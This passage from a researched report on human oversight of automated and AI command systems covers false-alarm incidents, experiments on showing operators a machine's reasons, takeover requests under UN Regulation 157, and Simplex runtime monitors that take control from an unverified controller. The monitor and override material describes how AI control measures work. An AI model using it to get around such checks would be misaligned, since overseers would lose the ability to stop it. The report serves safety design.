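People tell these two stories because they ended well. In other cases, including the Patriot shootdowns and the school strike, nobody stopped the error in time. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes another, from the Red Sea in December 2024. Within about a minute, the US cruiser fired missiles at two friendly jets, hitting one and missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a contact the crew had treated as an enemy missile carried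 friendly markings, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us," but this evidence came too late.

Two successes cannot show how often people catch false warnings. Petrov thought the outcome depended on who was on duty. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC, and Andrei said Petrov had not been scheduled to work that night. One of CNN's sources on the ship incident said that AI tools had produced similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Nobody has published a count of these errors or of how many went unnoticed.

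A sceptical operator can also reject a true warning. Suppose an office receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are false. An officer who rejects nine of the false warnings and nine of the 90 true ones has caught most of the false warnings, but half of his rejections are mistakes. No one knows how often officers would reject true warnings of nuclear attack, because there has never been a true warning.

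If the 1983 attack had been real, Petrov's judgement could have deprived Soviet leaders of much of the extra 15 minutes that the satellites were built to provide. They would still have had some time to respond, because the radars would have detected the warheads. Reporting a false attack as real could have led to a launch that nobody could take back, so it was safer to err on the side of doubt.

The officials could check the ship more closely at little risk as long as it stayed at sea and the aircraft stayed ready. If the components had been real and the ship an hour from port, a long check would have been riskier, because the cargo could have reached shore before the check was finished.

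## Experiments on what operators should be shown

Petrov had to work out for himself why the warning might be wrong, because the system reported launches without giving him reasons to believe or doubt them. Researchers have tested whether it helps to show operators a machine's reasons next to its conclusion. Most of these tests involved people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles, and the results conflict. In a 2016 experiment, people rejected many more bad plans when the display explained more. In 2025, a US Army laboratory advised hiding such explanations from pilots when they are busy.

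### Three levels of transparency

Most of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) of the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. The model applies these three steps to the machine the person supervises. Level 1 covers the machine's goal, its status and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasons for that action, including constraints and trade-offs. Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

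Suppose an AI command system orders a supply convoy to change its route. The entries below are invented.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator might catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | Leave the coast road at junction 4 and take the valley road, to reach the depot by 14:00 | The depot moved this morning, so the goal is out of date |
| 2. Reasons | Drone video from 11:10 shows people digging beside the coast road; the valley bridge can carry the heaviest truck | The people digging are army engineers repairing a drain |
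| 3. Prediction and uncertainty | Expected arrival 13:40, with a 90% chance of arriving by 14:00; no reading of the river level since 06:00 | It has rained all morning, so someone should check the bridge |

In every row, the operator catches the error because they have information that the system lacks. An operator who had never heard about the engineers would probably find the digging alarming and approve the order more readily than if the screen had shown no reason. The model also depends on the displayed reasons being the real ones, which may not be true of a language model.

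Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, rather than all three levels. Bhaskara (2017) reports this in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, and adds that nobody had tested it. In the convoy example, this shorter display would leave out the line about the digging, which is the one most likely to expose the mistake.

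### Commanding several vehicles with a fallible adviser

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who commanded a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In each block, Plan A was wrong three times because of information the agent did not take into account, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants received this kind of information in messages before each mission.

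The simplest display showed only the plan, such as searching a sector with a friendly boat. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors like speed and coverage. The third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara's review shows how often participants accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The first row below is calculated from the gains she reports, and the last column from the rejection rates.

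| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Bad plans accepted per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | 1.4 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 0.6 |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in five missions out of eight. Participants who saw only the plan were right in about 5.5, so their supervision added very little. With the fullest display, they were right in about 6.9. Telling participants what the agent was unsure of barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but they rejected bad ones more often, by 14 percentage points. For someone supervising a command system, rejecting more bad plans is more valuable than accepting more good ones, because accidents come from the bad orders that go ahead. Participants with the fullest display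 still accepted about one bad plan in five.

The extra information did not measurably slow participants' decisions or increase their workload, according to both their own ratings and objective measures. They trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but they also rejected more of its bad plans.

The experiment's conditions favoured explanation in two ways. Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, so the display accurately showed an incomplete calculation. Participants also had the information the agent lacked. If the agent recommended a boat for its speed and a message said that the commander wanted a quiet approach, participants could find the problem by comparing the two. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such message, and a display of reasons would probably have repeated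 the flight profile and the missing IFF reply, both of which pointed to a missile.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested a different kind of explanation in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. On a desktop simulator, they did four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, retuning radios on instruction, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

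The simulator could automate any of the four jobs. It estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software moved a job to the automation or suggested doing so. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software returned a job to the pilot or suggested doing so. Vogl and colleagues call each transfer a handoff.

The experiment compared two displays and two methods of handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a handoff and some control over how the software made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each job. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the transfer itself, and the pilot could neither start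 nor reverse a transfer. Each pilot flew a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

The table gives the paper's main results. Eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of variation in the scores that is associated with a given factor, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 large.

| Outcome | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher with transparent (η² = 0.35) | No reliable difference (0.07) |
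| Situation awareness | Better with opaque (0.29) | Better with voluntary (0.58) |
| Trust | No reliable difference (0.11) | Higher with voluntary (0.34) |

On this basis, Vogl and colleagues recommend that Army cockpits use opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, and show explanations only in training, during quiet phases of flight or when a pilot asks for them.

In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, a job moved to the automation because the pilot seemed overloaded, and came back because the pilot seemed to have too little to do. They set the automation to score about 80% on each job (85% on tracking), slightly better than a novice, and when it tuned the wrong radio channel the pilot heard static. But they kept its reliability the same in every session and included no breakdowns, so pilots never had to notice and diagnose a failure or take over because of one. The results therefore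 concern how people share work with automation that functions as intended.

Vogl and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small, that the sessions were too short to show how trust develops, and that a desktop simulator lacks the stress and stakes of a mission. They tested only two displays, so they cannot say whether a smaller or better panel would have done less harm.

### Checking the pilots' scores

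The claim that transparent displays raised workload is weaker than its effect size suggests. It comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, including questionnaires, pupil size, heart activity and task scores. Individually, only two differed reliably between the displays: a measure of multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of both before the analysis so that a higher number always meant more workload. The averages below use the original signs.

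| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload questionnaire | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction questions | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

On this reading, the pilots multitasked more efficiently with the transparent display and did slightly better on the warning lights. This is the opposite of what is written in the paper's text. Either the published averages have the wrong sign or the interpretation is reversed, and the paper does not include enough information to tell which. The pilots reported no difference in workload on the questionnaire.

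Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays helped pilots predict what would happen, but the prediction scores were higher with transparent displays, which raises a similar doubt. The scoring method may explain the discrepancy. They say they scored numerical answers by how far they were from the correct value, so a high score could mean a large error, but they also say that higher scores always meant better awareness.

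The comprehension scores do support the headline finding. Pilots understood the situation better with the opaque display, mainly when handoffs were forced (0.70 against 0.57). When the software requested the pilot's consent first, the scores were closer (0.85 against 0.82). If an army adopted voluntary handoffs, also hiding the panel would therefore improve comprehension only slightly.

### Asking before a handoff

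On average, voluntary handoffs made a larger difference to comprehension than the display did. Part of the advantage may come from the questions used to test comprehension. One question was about which jobs the automation had handled in the previous round, and a pilot who had approved each transfer would remember that more easily. Still, knowing what the automation is handling is useful in itself. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, apparently lost track of which mode his batteries were in.

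Pilots answered questions about the immediate state of the display slightly better with forced handoffs than with voluntary ones, in which they were asked first. On the radio job, however, they scored about 69 on average with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones, one of the largest differences in the experiment.

Vogl and colleagues' claim that voluntary handoffs improved the calibration of trust (how well a person's trust matches the machine's reliability) is harder to accept. They inferred trust largely from where the pilots looked. While the fuel task was automated, pilots spent about 26% of their looking time on it when handoffs were forced and 13% when they were voluntary. The researchers interpreted the shorter time as well-founded trust, but the automation got about a fifth of its work wrong, so pilots who watched it less may have been complacent. To show calibration, the experiment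 would have had to vary the automation's reliability and test whether trust changed with it. The pilots' answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ reliably between forced and voluntary handoffs.

Forced handoffs also have advantages over asking for consent. Each request takes the pilot's attention, mostly when the pilot is already busy, and an overwhelmed or incapacitated pilot may not answer. Vogl and colleagues accept this and would keep forced handoffs for emergencies such as an imminent collision. Frequent requests could also cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which the ten-minute sessions were probably too short to reveal.

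In AI command systems, the closest parallel to this experiment is software that extends its own authority, for example by moving from proposing orders to issuing them because the operator seems overloaded. The experiment gives some reason to make such software ask the operator first. It is much weaker evidence about the reverse case, in which a machine gives a job back to a person because it cannot handle something. The pilots got jobs back in quiet moments, whereas drivers of automated cars can have only seconds to take over.

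### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict over workload disappears among studies that used the same questionnaire. The Army experiment used the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. According to Bhaskara, three of the five earlier experiments she reviewed had also used it, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, and none of the three found that transparency changed the ratings. The Army pilots' ratings did not change either. These studies were small and could have missed a modest increase.

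Measures of situation awareness produce less consistent results. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers. One group saw the robot's status, another also saw the hazards and other conditions that affected it, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups did equally well on questions about what the robot was doing, although Boyce, Chen and colleagues conclude in the abstract that such displays could improve soldiers' awareness. Bhaskara reviews a later experiment with a similar robot, in which adding predicted outcomes to the robot's reasons improved people's understanding. That advantage was no longer statistically reliable when the display also showed uncertainty.

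None of these awareness scores measures whether people stop a bad order. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) came much closer to measuring this. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A software adviser recommended one vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and how easily it could be detected. The advice was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, participants also saw bar graphs of how the adviser had calculated each score.

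With the graphs, participants accepted good advice more often, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the adviser more, but they did not reject bad advice more often. Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants were better overall at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree with the adviser, whatever the advice was.

A made-up example shows why this matters for a takeover. Out of 100 recommendations, 75 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the 75 good recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 bad ones, making 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 66 of the good ones and still rejects 15 of the bad ones, making 81 correct decisions. In both cases, 10 bad recommendations go ahead, but supervision would seem to have improved if it were judged only by overall accuracy.

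Mercado's participants did reject more bad plans when they saw more. One likely reason for the difference is that the errors were easier to spot, because participants had received a message containing the evidence against a bad plan. In the 2024 experiment, participants could spot the adviser's mistakes only by comparing the graphs with the map. Sometimes the adviser had overlooked a factor such as rain, so the graph had no rain symbol, and people easily miss something that is absent. A green border around the vehicle that the adviser rated better may also have encouraged participants to agree.

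Another likely reason is how often people expected the machine to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants before each block how reliable the adviser would be. Explanations helped participants reject bad advice when they knew the adviser was less reliable, but not when reliability was high, perhaps because they no longer studied the explanations closely. Mercado's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people plenty of reason to check. A command system that errs once in a thousand orders would give operators very little reason to check, so these experiments may overstate how much explanations would help in service.

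Vogl and colleagues favour task load as the explanation for their result, because a busy pilot would have no attention to spare for another panel. This is plausible, but other experiments give it limited support. In one of their earlier studies, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people a second task that was not automated, and explanations still improved accuracy without adding to workload or decision time. They also report that studies of experts such as soldiers and nuclear plant operators in more realistic settings have generally found that transparency improved performance.

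Even the reviews do not settle whether an added panel increases mental workload, partly because people read them differently. Vogl and colleagues cite a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir for the risk that it does. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the same review for the finding that transparency can improve the use of automation without increasing workload. Vogl and colleagues also cite Gegoff's experiment as evidence of added workload, but according to Tatasciore and colleagues, explanations lowered perceived workload in that experiment. Task load could still matter in time-critical work, where Tatasciore and colleagues advise care with explanations because of a later experiment on ship navigation by van de Merwe's group.

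The amount of information on the screen is a better-supported explanation, although the evidence suggests that content matters more than quantity. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while answering messages and watching for threats. A software agent recommended route changes. Participants accepted many wrong changes when the agent gave no reason, and fewer when it gave one, such as dense fog in the area. The benefit disappeared when the agent also showed the time of the report it was relying on.

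Wright and colleagues thought that giving the time of a report had created ambiguity. If the fog report is an hour old, the fog may or may not have lifted, and the report's age alone does not help the operator decide which. Mercado's uncertainty statements specified the factor in doubt, which gave people something to check. A label that gives a source's age, like the illustrative one for the Chinese ship report, should therefore also indicate whether that age matters, for example by adding that fog in this valley usually clears within two hours.

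Unlike all of these explanations, the Army panel gave the software's reasons for moving a job to or from the pilot. It did not explain why the automation had tuned a particular radio channel, so it could not have helped a pilot notice that the channel was wrong. The Army result supports removing information that has no bearing on the operator's decision, but it is a poor reason to hide the grounds for an order that the operator has to approve.

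### Showing reasons always, on demand or at a trigger

None of these experiments compared a permanent explanation with one that appears on request or only when something triggers it, so the choice between the three has to rely on indirect evidence. Vogl and colleagues recommend explanations on demand, but the pilots in their experiment had the panel either for a whole session or not at all.

That evidence supports always showing a brief reason next to any order that needs approval. In Wright's convoy task, adding a single reason reduced wrong acceptances. In the experiments by Mercado and by Tatasciore, reasons improved decisions without slowing them down. But in a route-planning experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people with more information spent longer at each checkpoint. For a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, a few extra seconds of reading would use a noticeable part of that time.

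Explanations on demand keep the screen clear, but they rely on the operator to suspect a problem first. The targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" would have had little reason to open one. They suit details that affect few decisions, such as fuel estimates for routes the system rejected.

A triggered explanation solves the problem of attention only if the trigger is good. The obvious candidate is the machine's own confidence, which Tatasciore and colleagues also tested. About half of their participants saw every recommendation labelled with the adviser's confidence, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% respectively, and the labels were accurate.

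The labels had no overall benefit. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its bad advice, but they also rejected more of its good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They were more suspicious but no better at telling which advice was wrong. The bar graphs did not change this, although an explanation should have been most useful when the advice was doubtful.

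The accuracy of the labels also limits what such a trigger could achieve. The two labels appeared about equally often, so out of 100 recommendations, 50 came with high confidence and 5 of those were wrong, while 20 of the other 50 were wrong. A display that gave explanations only when confidence was low would have given none for one error in five, and people were most inclined to accept those errors.

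A trigger based on independent evidence would avoid some of this, because it could fire even when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong order. In the convoy example, the screen would always show the line about people digging beside the coast road with the order, and the operator could call up the distances and fuel figures. If the engineers' work schedule listed a repair crew at that spot, the software would show that entry next to the drone report before the operator could approve the change of route. Nobody has yet compared such a display with the alternatives in a test that makes errors as rare as they would be in service and counts how many bad orders people stop in time.

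## Takeover requests in automated cars

In most of the display experiments, people only had to judge a machine's advice. In an emergency, a person may also have to take over the machine's job before time runs out. Researchers have measured such takeovers most often in cars with conditional driving automation, which drive themselves on certain roads while the driver does something else. The driver must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request.

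*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets unusually exact rules for takeover requests in cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

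The current version took effect in January 2023. Regulators have since adopted four supplements. None of them changed the timing of requests, judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules were not yet in force on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) circulated the text to governments.

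### What triggers a request

The car must be able to recognise every situation in which the driver has to resume control. If the situation is known in advance, such as a motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If it encounters unexpected roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

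The car also checks that there is someone to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning and issues a request at most 15 seconds later. If a manufacturer allowed the full 30 and 15 seconds and the car began to stop 10 seconds after the request, a driver who lost consciousness at 130 km/h would travel about 2 km before the car started braking.

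The driver can also trigger a takeover request by pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator, provided the input is strong enough to look intentional. The request lets the driver make clear whether they want to drive. The Patriot software did not let the tactical director clarify his intent in this way before the F/A-18 shootdown, when his order to ready the launchers also fired a missile.

### The first ten seconds and after

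The table shows what happens over time when the driver of a car travelling at 130 km/h doesn't answer a takeover request. The regulation sets the first three times. The last is based on steady braking at 4 m/s², the most the car should normally use for this stop.

| Time since request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and shuts off films or other entertainment on its screens | 0 m |
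| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or jolt the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop, with hazard lights on and a more urgent warning | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The car keeps driving for the first ten seconds after a takeover request, and a driver who responds late can still take over while it is stopping. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. Once it has stopped, the system switches off and the car cannot move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

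The driver gets ten seconds only because the car can still drive safely in the meantime. At 130 km/h, its sensors must detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. If it detects a stationary lorry at that range and waits ten seconds for the driver to act, it will hit the lorry. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop behind the lorry by itself. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver, and it may block the driver from taking over until the danger has passed.

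When it stops itself, the car must choose the best stopping place available, such as a hard shoulder, but if it cannot reach one it stops in its own lane. A stationary car in a motorway lane can cause a crash, though it is usually safer than a moving car with nobody in control. Only cars that can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre may use the system above 60 km/h.

### Hands on the wheel

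Under the United Nations rules, a driver can complete the takeover by taking hold of the steering wheel, but the car may then switch the system off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are mainly looking at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing the system's off button. The force needed to override the steering must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, but the regulation sets no such condition for the pedals.

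These checks show where the driver's hands and eyes are, but not whether the driver has noticed the motorcyclist coming up on the left. A fast takeover can therefore be more dangerous than a slow one. In an invented case, a driver looks up from a film and takes hold of the wheel 2 seconds after the request, knows where the nearby vehicles are after 8 seconds, and is steering steadily after 12. Her takeover time would usually count as 2 seconds. But if the system switches off at that point, she drives for 6 seconds without knowing what is around her, although the car could have kept driving safely for at least 8 more.

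The regulation reduces this danger somewhat. After the takeover, the car may continue to help with steering and gradually withdraw that help, and automatic emergency braking stays on. The car may not fall back to a lesser form of continuous automation, which could leave the driver unsure who is doing what, and it must signal that the system is off. The regulation includes no standard test of the driver's understanding. The FIA, the international motoring federation, responded to the new autonomous-driving rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, which cautioned regulators against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise these systems.

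### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, provides the largest body of evidence on takeover times. On average, drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device or doing a visual task such as reading. Requests with a sound or vibration produced faster takeovers than a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

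These experiments may overestimate how well drivers take over, because a participant who faces several takeovers in an hour soon learns what to do. On the road, a driver may go months without a request, so the first takeover in an experiment is probably the best guide to a real one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean takeover time was highly correlated with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary. When the mean rises, the slowest drivers' times therefore tend to rise by more. Suppose the standard deviation is always half the mean. With a mean of 3 seconds, a driver three standard deviations slower than average takes 7.5 seconds. If a distracting task raises the mean to 5 seconds, a driver three standard deviations slower than average takes 12.5 seconds. That is an increase of 5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the mean, and it takes the slow driver past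 the point at which the car may begin its stop.

Even this may understate the problem, because the analysis used the studies' mean times, and individual drivers could have been much slower. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, made this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), which described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Urgency affects how quickly drivers take over, which makes it hard to turn these measurements into a time budget. Drivers who take 3 seconds when a crash is close might take 6 when they have 10 available, because they have time to finish a sentence first. The slower time would not show that they needed 6 seconds. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues want future research to distinguish between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so. The extra seconds may be useful if the driver spends them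 looking around.

Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covered 51 studies, including some of cars whose drivers must watch the road throughout. Alerts were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with times about 15% shorter. Drivers also took over faster in heavier traffic, though not necessarily more safely. A driver surrounded by other cars has more reason to hurry, but also more to understand before changing lanes.

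These results concern the speed of the takeover. Martens and Zhang stated that their meta-analysis had not examined its quality, which researchers judge by measures such as how sharply the driver brakes, how well the car stays in its lane and whether it crashes. An operator of a command system could also click "take control" quickly and then issue a bad order. A test should therefore record the first correct order as well as the first click.

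### Operators who did not step in

An automated car issues a request when the driver needs to take over. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) first let the human operator decide when to take over. Their system, built at Kyoto University, was an animated character that listened to someone talk about a subject such as a recent holiday and replied with short remarks or questions. A remote operator followed the conversation by video and could click a button to speak through the character.

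In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to take over whenever they felt the user was losing interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the conversations no better than those with the software alone. Kawai and colleagues suggested that the operators had not had time to get used to the system, that they felt it was rude to interrupt, or that some could not tell when they were needed.

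The researchers then added prompts that appeared on the operator's screen and gave the reason for taking over. Any of these conditions set one off:

- The user had been silent for more than four seconds.
- The user had given two very short replies in a row.
- The software had given three stock replies in a row, such as "I see".
- None of the software's last four replies had expressed a feeling or asked a follow-up question.

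In the main experiment, 60 students each had an eight-minute conversation. Twenty talked to the software alone, 20 to a human speaking through the character throughout, and 20 to the software with an operator who took over when prompted. In the third group, the operator took over a median of 4.5 times per session, speaking for about three seconds each time and 18.5 seconds in total, or roughly 4% of the conversation.

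Users in this group rated the character's empathy and interest higher than users who had the software alone did. Their average ratings for naturalness, satisfaction and timing were also higher, but those differences could have been due to chance. The full-time human scored best on every measure. Of the 16 users who experienced at least one takeover, 12 agreed that the takeovers had improved the conversation.

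The experiment did not test whether prompts overcome operators' reluctance to take over. The pilots and the main experiment differed in more than the prompts. One operator handled every prompted session, knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to take over when the message appeared. The paper reports the number of takeovers but not the number of prompts, so it is also unclear how often the operator ignored a prompt. A proper test would randomly assign many operators to work with or without prompts and compare how often they took over when they should have.

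The pilots are still a reason not to rely on an operator's initiative. Many of these operators held back even though interrupting a chat about a holiday carries almost no risk. An officer who stops an operation in front of colleagues risks far more embarrassment. A prompt might help by giving the officer a reason to stop that does not depend on personal doubt. Practice and a clear statement that needless stops will go unpunished might also help, though Kawai and colleagues tested neither.

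Their design would be dangerous in a command system because the operator could take over only when the software issued a prompt, and so could not rescue a conversation if the software failed to detect the problem. The driver of an automated car, by contrast, can override the system at any time.

### From one driver to a command post

Under the regulation, a car starts to stop when the driver does not respond to a takeover request, and command systems could copy this approach. Patriot's automatic mode did the opposite and fired unless an operator halted it. Designers have to decide beforehand what a command system will do when it needs a human decision and gets none, because an operator who has collapsed or is dealing with another alarm cannot choose at that moment. A good default also makes slow operators less dangerous. In a car with a safe place to stop, a driver who takes 20 seconds to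 respond usually causes a delay rather than a crash.

It is harder to find a safe default for a command system, as these invented cases show.

| System that gets no answer | Possible default | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software routing a supply convoy | Send the trucks to the next agreed halt | Stationary trucks are easier to attack |
| Software changing medical records | Finish the current record, then pause | A patient's new prescription waits in the queue |
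| Air defence software tracking an unidentified object | Hold fire | The object is a missile |

No default is always safe in air defence, so commanders might have to set one for each mission. The time limit would also have to vary, because a convoy might have several minutes and a Patriot crew only one minute.

The evidence on alerts probably transfers better to command systems. A command system should use sound or vibration for urgent requests, state the reason, and escalate within seconds if nobody responds. It should also clear unrelated windows from the operator's screen, as the car shuts off the driver's film. But an operator may hear alarms from several systems, whereas a driver receives one request at a time, so designers would have to test whether another sound still stood out. Checking beforehand that someone is awake at the console would also carry over.

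A driver has two advantages that many operators lack. First, a driver can look up and check the road directly, whereas an operator may see only what the command system displays. Second, a driver knows how to drive and can usually continue without learning what the car did in the last half hour. Someone taking over a military operation needs to know which orders the software has issued, who is carrying them out and which are still waiting. The ten seconds in the regulation therefore don't show how long an operator would need, and each command system would need its own measurements.

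Takeover requests also cover only problems the software can detect. A car that misread a road sign with high confidence would issue no request, just as the Patriot software detected no problem when it misidentified the Tornado. Operators need another way to discover such errors, and must be able to stop the system without waiting for a request.

Finally, a car has one clearly identified driver, whereas several people in a command post may see the same request. If two operators each miss 10% of requests independently, both will miss the same request only 1% of the time. But if each leaves it to the other, as in the hiring example, adding a second person could make the response slower. The request should go to a named person first, then pass to a named deputy after a few seconds. The deputy should still have enough time to understand the situation before the default takes effect.

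## Automatic triggers in aircraft and a proposed gate for military AI

An automated car does not issue a takeover request when its software fails to detect its own error. Aerospace engineers often deal with this problem by running a second, much simpler program alongside the first. The second program checks only whether the aircraft could still escape if the first program's next decision turned out badly, and it takes control just before escape would become impossible.

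Engineers call this runtime monitoring or runtime assurance. One of its main forms, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such techniques are becoming more important as controllers begin to include unverified machine learning.

### How Simplex decides when to switch

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The complex controller normally controls the vehicle, and may be a neural network, a large piece of conventional software or a person. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking to a halt, that engineers can usually verify in advance. Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would leave the vehicle. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise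 the backup takes over.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* why this appeals to people who build with AI. The monitor treats the complex controller as a black box, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers don't have to verify it again after every software update. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

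The difficult part is deciding where to switch. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. The backup has to take over while stopping is still possible. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The monitor must also allow for the time T between one check and full braking, and assume that the complex controller spends that time doing the worst thing it can, which here is accelerating at its maximum rate a. The car is therefore safe only while

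distance to the wall ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect. The last term is the distance it needs to stop from the higher speed it has reached by then. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

| Assumptions | The backup must take over at |
|---|---|
| Brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and respond instantly | 25 m |
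| The same brakes, but 0.3 s pass first while the car accelerates at 3 m/s² | 33 m |
| The same delay, on a wet road that halves the braking | 61 m |

A monitor always set for a wet road would brake about 27 m too early on a dry one. This would annoy drivers, and some would try to turn the monitor off. A boundary that is safer in the worst case therefore causes more needless interventions in ordinary conditions, unless the monitor can detect road conditions.

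For a car and a wall, engineers can work out the boundary beforehand. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which starts with every state from which the backup can recover and shrinks that region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks. For more complicated vehicles the region is hard to calculate, and engineers often have to use one much smaller than the true region. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during the journey and switch to the backup when the simulation only just succeeds. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction gets less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates every position an autonomous vehicle could reach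 and switches to the backup if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the vehicle was safe, the complex controller might steer straight back to the boundary, and control could switch between it and the backup several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this by keeping the backup in control long enough to stabilise the vehicle.

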